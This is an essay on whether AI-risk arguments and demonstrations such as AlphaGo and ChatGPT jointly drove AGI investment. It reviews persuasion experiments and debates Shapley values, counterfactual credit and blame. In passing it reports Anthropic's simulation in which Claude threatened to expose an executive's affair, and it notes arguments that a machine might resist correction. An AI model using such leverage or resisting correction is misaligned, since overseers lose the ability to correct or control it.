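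Neither Metaculus forecasts nor bond prices show whether arguments about AI risk changed how people interpreted AI releases. Metaculus combines forecasts from people who have read Bostrom and people who haven't, so its median could move the same way whether or not his readers reacted more strongly to a new model. Bond prices similarly combine the views of everyone who trades. Even if yields had risen after every release, as the simple theory predicts, this would not have shown that investors feared AI, because expecting either an economic boom or extinction raises interest rates.

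The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could come closer to an answer because its organisers question the same people repeatedly. If they also asked members what they had read about AI risk, they could compare how far the forecasts of readers and non-readers moved after a major release. Members would still have chosen their own reading, though, so the reading might not be the cause of any difference.

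## Experiments on what changes people's view of AI

People choose what they read, which makes it hard to tell whether a text changed their views. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning texts at random. The groups then start out much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the text. Several teams have tested warnings about AI this way, and others have given randomly chosen people a chatbot to try.

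### Human-like wording and explicit warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run between January and May 2026 on Americans with no background in computer science. They answered questions about their views on AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test, which left 815. Of these, 718 read neutral articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half the articles used human-like wording, such as how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and half used plain wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The other 97 people read explicit warnings about AI.

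The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on thirteen measures. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve and was inconclusive on the other. This counts against the view of O'Shaughnessy and others that human-like language leads people to overrate AI. But one sitting can't reproduce the effect of hearing such language for years. About 89% of the participants had also used a chatbot already, so they weren't judging from the article alone.

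The warnings did change some views, though not the ones that matter most here.

| Measure | Before the warnings | After | Change among the 718 other readers, by group | Bayes factor for the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 | 1.85 | +0.05 to +0.13 | 147,324 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | +0.13 to +0.27 | 37 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.29 to −0.75 | 0.68 |
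| AI will match or replace human workers | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.01 to +0.02 | 0.14 |

The first three measures use a four-point scale, and the last runs from 0 to 1. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the answers are if the warnings had an effect than if they had none. Hou and colleagues treat a factor above 3 as evidence of an effect and one below a third as evidence against it. By that standard, the warnings made people gloomier about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but didn't change their expectations about work overall. The share who thought AI would put human experts out of a job rose by about nine percentage points, but the evidence for that rise was inconclusive.

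People feared losing control slightly less after reading about catastrophe, probably because the questions changed. Before the reading, participants judged fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in all five groups, but least among people who had read the warnings. It fell by an average of about 0.55 points in the other groups, so the warnings may have left their readers about 0.4 points more fearful than they would otherwise have been. Compared with just the people who had read about language models, the gap is about 0.2. Hou and colleagues tested the warnings group against its own earlier answers and not against the other groups, so this comparison is only suggestive.

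The warnings also mixed arguments with demonstrations. The three texts were a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper report on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Readers who became more pessimistic may have been persuaded by the arguments about future AI or shocked by what an existing model had done.

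### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used much shorter texts and many more people. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw five about present harms such as bias, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not style.

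Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. So a few headlines can make AI seem slightly more dangerous.

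The same headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, although critics of extinction warnings had feared they would. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the same adjustment. In the third, which had more participants, they rated it a negligible 0.11 points higher. People worried more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had seen. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

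Hoes and Gilardi's groups resemble those needed to test whether warnings advertise AI better than praise does. But in their main question, they asked how likely AI was to cause a given harm or be capable of causing it. Someone can think AI is more capable of causing a disaster without thinking it is more useful or more worth investing in. Hoes and Gilardi also recognised that the question combined a harm's likelihood with its severity, so they added separate questions about each.

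*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes a nationally representative survey in which Americans read a sentence about AI, some of them with a picture. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read that it could improve lives and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that people get their view of AI from science fiction, since most participants had presumably already seen such robots.

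In the other experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different predictions of when "transformative AI" would arrive, some as early as 2026 and some as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their own jobs but didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses to happen. Risk arguments may also do little to change people's forecasts unless something else makes the arguments believable. A good demonstration might do that, but Menon and Zhang did not test it.

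### An hour at Harvard

Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and questions from the audience for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

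Kestin and Soares then grouped people by how much they had already heard about the subject. One person had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so their starting points don't explain why the experts' estimates changed less. This pattern is what one would expect if the argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it. But only two of the ten experts changed their answer, and Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people might judge their earlier knowledge by what they had just learned.

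The bigger weakness is that there was no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour among worried people, or because they sensed what answer the speaker wanted. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and their average estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that the median AI researcher gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the exercise.

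### Experts who read a few pages

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were a piece by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

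After reading, the experts were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that they hold stable worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an agent that people may not be able to control. The small sample could also explain the result. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study would probably have missed an effect as modest as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

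Field's statements are still closer to the question of how people read demonstrations than the other researchers' questions are. Before the reading, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 27% thought existing methods of machine learning could produce it. Someone who believes that existing methods can't produce AGI has a good reason to see even an impressive language model as a tool. One respondent complained that the text extrapolated from a set of data points, which "anyone with a scientific brain" would know not to do. Arguments and demonstrations get mixed in such a text because the argument is based on what earlier systems had done, so a reader who isn't impressed by the systems won't be impressed by the argument.

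About 63% of these experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, the central step in Bostrom's argument for AI risk, or had only heard the name. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Learning about the idea may have worried them, or people who were already worried may have sought it out.

### Letting people try a chatbot

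Fewer researchers have randomly assigned people to use a working system. In April 2023, when many people had barely used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues randomly assigned some of their 220 participants to have a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, and the others to have none. They reported in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* that the conversation affected people's local sentiments but not their view of AI in general.

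Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran a larger experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who used generative AI were more positive about it afterward and felt no more personally at risk, although they were more supportive of progressive social policies. They apparently experienced the demonstration as a pleasant encounter with a useful tool.

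Both results fit poorly with the simplest version of the demonstration account, in which seeing a capable system is enough to change how people think about AI. But a short session with an early chatbot is a weak demonstration. Bengio changed his mind only after a month or two with ChatGPT, and then GPT-4. Neither team set out to measure whether people thought AGI was nearer, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot can also conclude that it is a step toward something much more powerful.

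### Why neither kind of study is enough

The complementary account says that two causes work together, but none of these teams varied both. Hoes and Gilardi varied only what people read about AI, while Schmidt and Haslberger varied only whether they used it. Even perfect results from both kinds of study would give only the separate effect of each cause, leaving their joint effect unknown. One cause may have no effect alone but still strengthen the other, and researchers can find that out only by exposing some people to both.

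Researchers can't settle this by comparing published experiments, because the participants, dates and questions all differ. Hou's warnings contained some argument and some demonstration, but everyone in that group received all the material, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### An experiment with four groups

The right experiment would randomly assign people to read an argument about AI risk, see a demonstration, do both or do neither. To keep everything else equal, people who don't get the argument would read something of the same length on another subject, and people who don't get the demonstration would spend the same time on unrelated software. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano have shown that the demonstration part is practical. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes how, in June 2023, they randomly assigned some of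 402 Americans to spend at least ten minutes with a chatbot before answering questions about AI's dangers.

The argument should make a case for AI risk without describing any recent system, which rules out texts like Anthropic's report. The demonstration should show people something they haven't seen a machine do, without commentary on what it means, so that they aren't also exposed to the company's own talk of AGI.

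The three forms of the complementary account call for different measurements. To test the weak form, on which the arguments supply only vocabulary, researchers could ask people to describe the demonstration in their own words and count phrases such as "losing control". For the middle form, they need a numerical estimate, such as the probability people give to AGI within twenty years. They could also ask how likely a system like the one demonstrated would be to exist by now if AGI were more than fifty years away, which comes closer to measuring how people interpret the demonstration. For the strong form, they should observe behavior. They could pay participants a bonus, let them invest some of it in an AI fund or donate it to a safety charity, and check a few weeks later who had signed up for a course on AI.

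The table gives invented results for the probability question, starting from a group that puts the chance of AGI within twenty years at 10%.

| If this is true | Neither | Argument only | Demonstration only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only demonstrations matter | 10% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Only arguments matter | 10% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 1 |
| Both matter, separately | 10% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
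| Arguments change how people read demonstrations | 10% | 14% | 14% | 50% | 4 |

The last column compares odds instead of probabilities:

interaction = (odds with both ÷ odds with argument only) ÷ (odds with demonstration only ÷ odds with neither)

The first bracket is the factor by which the demonstration multiplies the odds for people who have read the argument, and the second is the same factor for people who haven't. If the answer is 1, the argument has not changed what people take the demonstration to show. In the third row, the combination adds 40 percentage points and the separate effects add up to 30, but Bayes' rule alone produces the extra 10. Those 10 points could still matter to an investor who acts only above some threshold, and a researcher could use the same four outcomes to divide the influence between the argument and the demonstration.

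The result could also be below 1. If a warning leads people to expect spectacular machines, an ordinary chatbot might disappoint them. Or the argument and the demonstration might be substitutes, so that either one is enough to make someone take AGI seriously and the other adds little. Goertzel, for example, knew the arguments well and was less impressed by Watson than many journalists were.

A third text that presents superintelligence as good news, as Kurzweil does, would be a useful addition. If its readers react to the demonstration as strongly as readers of the warning do, then the idea of AGI changes how people interpret the demonstration, whether or not it is presented as a danger.

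The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a short text moves answers by a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), which is roughly the effect one might hope for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size between two groups, researchers need about 250 people in each. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 500 people in each of four groups, or 2,000 in all, because it depends on four averages instead of two, each with its own error. If the interaction is half that size, the total is about 8,000. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that, so the cost is not prohibitive.

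### Investors and researchers

The experiment would be much harder to run on the people whose decisions built the AI companies than on online volunteers. In Field's survey, about 8% of the researchers who received an email got past the reading, so finding 2,000 of them would take around 25,000 emails. There are far fewer people who can invest a billion dollars, and they have assistants who screen survey requests.

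Most influential people have also already heard that AI might be dangerous and used a chatbot. Investors who had done neither would be hard to find in 2026, and they would be unrepresentative. Another warning probably does little to change views, as the small shifts among well-informed people at Harvard suggest. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of one influential group in both 2022 and 2023, so it is possible to survey busy people repeatedly. But such surveys can't show whether ChatGPT or the warnings changed views, because the officials could have encountered both between surveys.

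Researchers may also learn little about large investments from how a volunteer allocates five dollars. A half-hour session does not resemble the way Microsoft decided to invest in OpenAI, and an investor who suspects that researchers are testing the effect of a warning may give the answer that suits their portfolio.

Students would be a reasonable compromise as subjects, because they know less of the debate than professionals do and some would later work in AI laboratories. A university could randomly vary what its new computer science students read and which AI systems they try in their first term, then follow their choice of courses and jobs for several years. Because these students would have grown up with chatbots, the experiment would measure how arguments affect the way people interpret demonstrations now, and would be only weak evidence of how Bostrom's book affected the way people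 interpreted AlphaGo in 2016.

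## How to divide influence between arguments and demonstrations

Even if researchers could run the four-group experiment on history and found that arguments about AI risk and demonstrations of AI strengthened each other, people would still disagree about how much the arguments had mattered. When two causes work together, that question can mean several things, each with its own answer.

### An invented example

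In this example, yearly investment in AGI depends only on whether the world has had the arguments, the demonstrations, both or neither. The investment figures for these four cases are invented, and their unit doesn't matter.

| | No demonstrations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 10 | 40 |
| Arguments | 12 | 70 |

The two causes together raise investment by 60. Arguments alone add only 2, since few people will fund a machine that exists only in books, and demonstrations alone add 30. The remaining 28 appears only when both causes are present. This is the interaction, measured here in amounts instead of odds:

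70 − 12 − 40 + 10 = 28

We can start from the world with both causes and remove one. Without the arguments, investment falls from 70 to 40, so their counterfactual contribution is 30. Without the demonstrations, it falls from 70 to 12, so theirs is 58. These contributions add up to 88, although investment rose by only 60. The extra 28 is the interaction between the two causes, which is counted twice because it disappears when either one is removed.

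A third method comes from Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician who worked out how to divide what a team earns among its members. A cause's *Shapley value* is the average of what it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. If the arguments come first, they add 2 and the demonstrations then add 58. If the demonstrations come first, they add 30 and the arguments then add another 30. The averages are 16 for the arguments and 44 for the demonstrations, which add up to exactly 60. With only two causes, this amounts to giving each the effect it has alone plus half of the interaction.

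| Method | Arguments | Demonstrations | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 2 | 30 | 32 | What would this cause have done without the other? |
| Counterfactual contribution | 30 | 58 | 88 | What would the world have lost without this cause? |
| Shapley value | 16 | 44 | 60 | How can we split the whole rise without counting anything twice? |

So two people can describe the same history correctly even if one says the arguments accounted for almost none of the rise (2 out of 60) and the other says they accounted for half of it (30 out of 60).

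### Credit for what is done and choices about what to do

Members of effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, have argued over these methods for years because several charities often claim credit for the same result. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) compared the problem to one at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when groups using different methods counted a single death two or three times.

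*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, by another contributor to the movement's online forum, defends the plain counterfactual. In its example, Victoria gives $1 million to animal charities. The donation depended on both an organisation that persuaded her to give and another that recommended the charities, so each of the three can truthfully say that it would not have happened without them. But it would be a mistake to add their claims together and conclude that they achieved $3 million. To find what the three achieved jointly, we have to imagine all of them absent, which gives $1 million.

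Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, replied that counterfactuals go wrong even when nobody adds them up. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently. Had either never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero and nobody gets credit for calculus. Shapley values give each of them half. Sempere argued that this is the only method with a few simple properties: the shares add up to the total, equivalent contributors get equal shares, and the order in which people act makes no difference. *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, posted on the same forum, went further and called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperative work.

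The defender of counterfactuals had a good objection to Shapley values. Suppose a project worth $1 billion is about to fail, and you can save it by spending $2. If you take only a billionth of the credit because so many people worked on it before you, your share is $1 and you should keep your money, which is plainly the wrong decision. One commenter, who had criticised plain counterfactuals but did not claim to know Shapley values well, agreed that Shapley values seem to fail badly here. Another suggested repairing them by subtracting what everyone else could have done with their time and money.

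The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A writer deciding whether to publish another warning needs to know how much difference publishing would make. In the table's example, that difference is 30, provided the demonstrations will come anyway. The figure of 16 would mislead the writer, because removing the arguments never takes investment from 70 to 54. It is more useful to a historian who wants to divide a completed rise among its causes.

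The Shapley values also depend on what the historian counts as one cause. Demonstrations such as AlphaGo needed both learning algorithms and fast chips. If we list these as two causes, neither of which has any effect without the other, the Shapley value of the arguments falls from 16 to about 11, although the history is the same. If we split the arguments into two parts that work only together, such as the claim that AGI is possible and the claim that it is dangerous, their combined value is almost 21. Sempere found the same effect in a vaccination example, where the cost-effectiveness of a small charity changed when he treated the Indian government as ten agencies instead of one.

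Shapley values also give equal weight to orders that never occurred. Good's essay came decades before AlphaGo, but the average includes a history in which it came afterwards. Watson (2021) raised a similar objection to using Shapley values to explain which inputs drove a machine-learning prediction. *Rational Shapley Values* argues that such scores are insensitive to context and proposes combining them with counterfactuals.

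### Whether a true share exists

Perhaps the separate shares of influence that all these methods try to measure don't exist. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic case for this in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), which argued against attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. If two men lay bricks, he wrote, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare volumes of mortar and brick. When causes interact, he concluded, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much of a single event each one caused.

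The philosopher Elliott Sober compared this problem with physics in 1988. When gravity and an electric field both pull on a particle, we can measure the two forces in the same unit and add them, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributed to the particle's acceleration. Genes and environment don't add up in this way. Neither do books and Go matches in the invented example, so if someone read Bostrom and saw AlphaGo, we can't divide their belief into an amount from each.

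Sober's contrast explains why the interaction matters so much here. If there were no interaction, both causes together would give 42 instead of 70, and all three methods would assign 2 to the arguments and 30 to the demonstrations. The methods differ only in how they divide the 28 that comes from the interaction, and nothing in the history shows which division is right. Shapley's equal split is a convention that many people find fair.

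The size of the interaction also depends on whether we measure investment in amounts or multiples. Venture capitalists often think in multiples. In the example, arguments multiply investment by 1.2 without demonstrations and by 1.75 with them. If we apply Shapley's method to multiples instead of amounts, the arguments get about 19% of the rise instead of 27%. If investment with both causes were 48, there would be an interaction of 6 in amounts but none in multiples, because the separate multiples of 1.2 and 4 would give the combined multiple of 4.8. Two people could then disagree about whether the causes were complementary only because one measured amounts and the other measured multiples.

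Scientists often avoid the problem by asking how much of the variation in a group each cause explains. Lewontin thought this replaced the original question with a different one. Suppose a hundred investors behave as in the table. If all of them have seen the demonstrations but only half know the arguments, half will invest 70 and half 40, and the arguments will explain all the variation. If all of them know the arguments but only half have seen a demonstration, the demonstrations will explain all of it, even though the causes work the same way in both cases. A survey of investors in 2026, nearly all of whom have used a chatbot, might therefore make the arguments look decisive only because exposure to demonstrations varied so little.

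The philosopher Robert Northcott thinks analysis of variance, the usual technique in biology for measuring causal strength, is ill-suited to the job, and he offers an alternative. But *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) also reports wide agreement that in a single case it makes no sense to give special credit to one of two entangled causes. The rise of AGI is a single case. We can still ask what would have happened without the arguments, because answering that doesn't require dividing credit between causes.

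### Whether someone else would have supplied the idea

In the table, demonstrations without risk arguments bring investment to 40. That assumes nobody else would have told investors that AlphaGo or ChatGPT was a step toward AGI. But science fiction, Kurzweil's books and the laboratories' own publicity could have given people that idea. Suppose these sources would have replaced most of the arguments' effect, so that investment without the risk arguments would have been 65. The counterfactual contribution of the arguments then falls from 30 to 5.

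The defender of counterfactuals argued that a charity's impact should be compared with what others would have done in its absence. If a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and the British government would otherwise have spent $500,000 on the same nets, the charity can't claim credit for the whole million, though it can add whatever good the government did with its money instead. A writer's influence should be judged the same way.

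Replaceability also changes the Shapley values. Suppose the other sources are a third cause with the same effect as the risk arguments. With demonstrations, either source brings investment to 65 and both together bring it to 70, while without demonstrations they bring it to 12, alone or together. The risk arguments and the other sources then get 6.5 each. Like Newton and Leibniz, they share the credit for an idea that either could have supplied.

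How replaceable the arguments were is a factual question, and the evidence differs by period. For recent years, an economic model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* suggests they were highly replaceable. Companies in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the market is large enough, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Such companies would need no reason to race beyond the size of the market. But the model starts with companies that already see AGI as something they can win, so it doesn't explain how they came to see it that way.

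The argument that the laboratories were hard to replace is strongest for the early years. A contributor to the discussion of *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* thinks other companies would not have taken the laboratories' place, because the laboratories' founders believed in AGI and started when the subject was taboo and other work looked more profitable. Legg's memory of researchers rolling their eyes fits this. It shows that few people wanted to build AGI in 2010, but not that those few needed a warning to inspire them, and Legg himself credited Kurzweil.

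henryaj makes a similar point about language models. He compares the effective altruists who worked at AI companies with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb and at first kept his findings quiet. Szilard urged the United States to build the weapon only when he believed Germany was doing so. In the case of AI, henryaj says, it isn't obvious that anyone else was pouring millions of dollars into training language models. He admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

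How replaceable the arguments were also depends on the date, because other sources might eventually have supplied the idea of AGI, but more slowly. Suppose investment doubles every year and the risk arguments brought the whole process forward by one year. Half the investment in any given year is then due to the arguments, but without them the world would have reached the same level a year later. These are two descriptions of the same contribution, and people who want to blame the risk writers will probably prefer the first.

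### Arguments that helped to make the demonstrations

So far the example has treated the arguments and the demonstrations as independent, but some of the arguments helped bring the demonstrations about. OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI before Google partly because they feared it, and their company later made ChatGPT. Without the arguments, some of the demonstrations might not have happened.

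If nobody would have built AlphaGo or ChatGPT without the arguments, investment would have stayed at 10, and the counterfactual contribution of the arguments would be the full 60. If Google and others would still have produced weaker demonstrations, which on their own would have brought investment to 25, the contribution would be 45. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, since Google built BERT and was not founded out of fear of AI.

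The arguments also depended on demonstrations, because Good wrote his essay partly in response to the Perceptron. If early demonstrations inspired the arguments, removing every demonstration since the 1950s might remove the arguments too, and the demonstrations would also get the full 60.

People who feared AI also contributed engineering. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to be a helpful assistant. They meant it to make AI do what people want. According to henryaj, it proved essential for building the assistants he now worries about.

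Amodei's part in the next stage is one of the better cases for the strong form of the complementary account. A 62-page transcript shows him debating strategy with Yudkowsky in October 2013, so he knew the arguments well. By Karen Hao's account, which henryaj quotes, he later saw scaling up language models as the fastest path to AGI. After OpenAI had built a modestly enlarged GPT-2, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for the next model. But OpenAI was founded on the same worries, and many of his colleagues there doubted that the plan would even work. Amodei probably differed from them in his technical judgment about scaling.

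Funding is even harder to classify. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, invested in DeepMind in 2011 and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Torres writes in Salon that Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced Tallinn that AGI could threaten humanity's existence. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) lists other funding linked to the AI safety movement, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI from the foundation Open Philanthropy and $500 million for Anthropic from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Remmelt asks what would have happened without this money but doesn't claim to know.

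These payments are strong evidence that people who feared AI helped the companies, but weaker evidence about how the arguments affected anyone's view of a demonstration. Tallinn's money for DeepMind came years before AlphaGo, and a donor can fund a laboratory because its staff seem careful, whatever its latest system can do. Counting the grants, engineering and introductions as effects of the arguments gives a much larger estimate of their influence than counting only what readers concluded from a match or a chatbot, so anyone giving an estimate should say which effects it includes.

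### Contribution and blame

A person's blame for a bad outcome can be much larger or smaller than their contribution to it. Neuron Makers quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have". If that is true, his counterfactual contribution is small. But the same excuse would be a poor defence for a burglar whose accomplice was waiting to take his place, and Hinton's phrasing suggests he did not find it fully convincing.

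Sempere's example about GPT-2 shows the difficulty of dividing influence. Ten people each copy a dangerous model and release it, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual contribution is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway, while each person's Shapley value is 1 million units. Many people would hold each of the ten fully responsible, which is possible because shares of blame, unlike shares of a cause, don't have to add up to the whole.

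Blame depends partly on what people could have foreseen. Someone who wrote about superintelligence in 2001 could hardly have predicted that the idea would help to raise billions of dollars. In 2011, though, Legg wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century" while running a company to build it. From then on, readers of the site could see that a person might believe AGI was dangerous and build it anyway, and after OpenAI's launch in 2015 this was obvious. By 2023, however, most investors had met the idea of AGI in many other places, so one more warning probably changed little. In general, then, later writers could better foresee the effect but contributed less to it.

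Intentions also differed, even within one person's work. Yudkowsky set up a mailing list in 2001 whose stated subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", so drawing people into building AGI would have fit its purpose. He later opposed OpenAI from the day it launched, and if his warnings helped the company, he did not want them to.

Alexander (2026), who also wrote the essay on openness that Hassabis sent to Musk, defends the sincerity of people who founded companies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that Amodei was discussing the danger years before he had a company to promote. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei publicly worried about an "arms race" and hoped that laboratories would cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to executives that OpenAI might form a coalition of laboratories that would eventually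 work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell a product, but it is much less useful as a defence against blame. He feared a race in 2017 and co-founded a competitor in 2021, so he had foreseen the harm. He may still have been right to co-found the company, if having a careful company in the lead makes the race safer.

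Investors also made free choices. DT Next reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, but Thiel decided to invest. Courts often hold that responsibility passes to whoever makes a later, free and informed decision. That protects someone who publishes a warning better than someone who introduces founders to an investor, since the introduction invites an investment. Thiel also had less excuse if he knew the case for fearing AGI, because he could then foresee what he was funding. In that respect, the warnings may have added to investors' blame while adding little to the writers' own.

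### Two common claims

Torres claims that there would probably be no AGI race without the people warning of doom, relying partly on Altman's post about Yudkowsky. The claim requires the arguments to have been hard to replace for about fifteen years, so that no other group of believers and no large company would have started a race in that time. It also requires most of the important demonstrations to have depended on the laboratories that the worriers founded or funded. In the example, investment without the arguments would have to stay near 10, because an investment of 40 would still be a smaller race.

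Torres also counts the community's conferences, mailing lists and grants, so the claim could be true even if its warnings changed nobody's mind.

A commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* made the charge in another form, writing that "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside, the AI Safety community has created the AGI race." We can say who did something without considering counterfactuals. Newton invented calculus even if Leibniz was about to, and some people in the safety community founded and funded the leading laboratories. But a reader who wants to know whether the race would exist without them, or whether to support such people in future, needs to consider the counterfactual.

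The rise in investment after ChatGPT's release can't settle the opposite claim, that the warnings had no effect on the race. In the example, investment rises from 10 to 40 without the arguments and from 12 to 70 with them, so someone who sees only the actual rise can't tell whether the arguments contributed. Swoboda and colleagues write that there is "no evidence" that talk of extinction caused the rise, which comes close to saying that it had no effect, but they don't go that far.

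The claim that the arguments had no effect requires more assumptions. Either they did nothing, alone or in combination with demonstrations, or other sources would have fully replaced them just as quickly. Anyone making this claim must also explain away OpenAI's founding emails or assume that a similar company would have appeared at about the same time. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that further warnings may have added almost nothing to ChatGPT's own effect, because by late 2022 the laboratories existed and the idea of AGI was already widespread.

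### The same arguments and caution

Both claims concern investment, but people who come to see AI systems as steps toward a dangerous superintelligence have a reason to slow down as well as a reason to get there first. In September 2026 the laboratories were asking for help in slowing down, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, answered that the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won’t pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". Bessent and the laboratories agreed that the technology was enormously important but drew opposite conclusions. Bessent was also arguing from replaceability, this time between countries. He assumed that China would race at full speed whether or not the United States did, which would be false if each country is racing partly because the other is.

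To include caution, the example needs a second outcome, spending on safety. Suppose that with demonstrations and the other sources of the AGI idea, but without the risk arguments, the world invests 65 in AGI, including 1 for safety. With the risk arguments, it invests 70, including 4 for safety. The arguments have then raised total investment by about 8% and quadrupled safety spending. If investment without the arguments had been 40, as in the first table, the same extra safety spending would have come with a 75% rise in investment. Someone who thinks each unit of safety spending prevents far more harm than a unit of investment causes might welcome the arguments in both cases, but someone who thinks safety research mostly helps companies build faster would regret them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is partial evidence for the second view, since it began as safety work and made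 chatbots much more useful.

Investment in AGI may also have depended less on the arguments than caution did. Kurzweil and the laboratories could tell investors that AGI was coming and would make them rich, and films could make people afraid of it. Unlike these other sources, Bostrom and Russell explained why a machine with an ordinary goal might resist correction and what researchers could do about it. If so, without the risk writers there might have been nearly as much money in AGI but considerably less research on controlling it.

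The spread of caution among researchers is easier to document than its cause. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. These researchers had by then seen both the arguments and GPT-4, so separating the two influences is a problem here, as it is with investment. Bengio became afraid only when he combined what he had learned from Russell with what the chatbots could do. Anyone who blames the writers for the whole joint effect of arguments and demonstrations on AGI investment should also credit them with the whole joint effect on the scientists who now want to slow AGI down.
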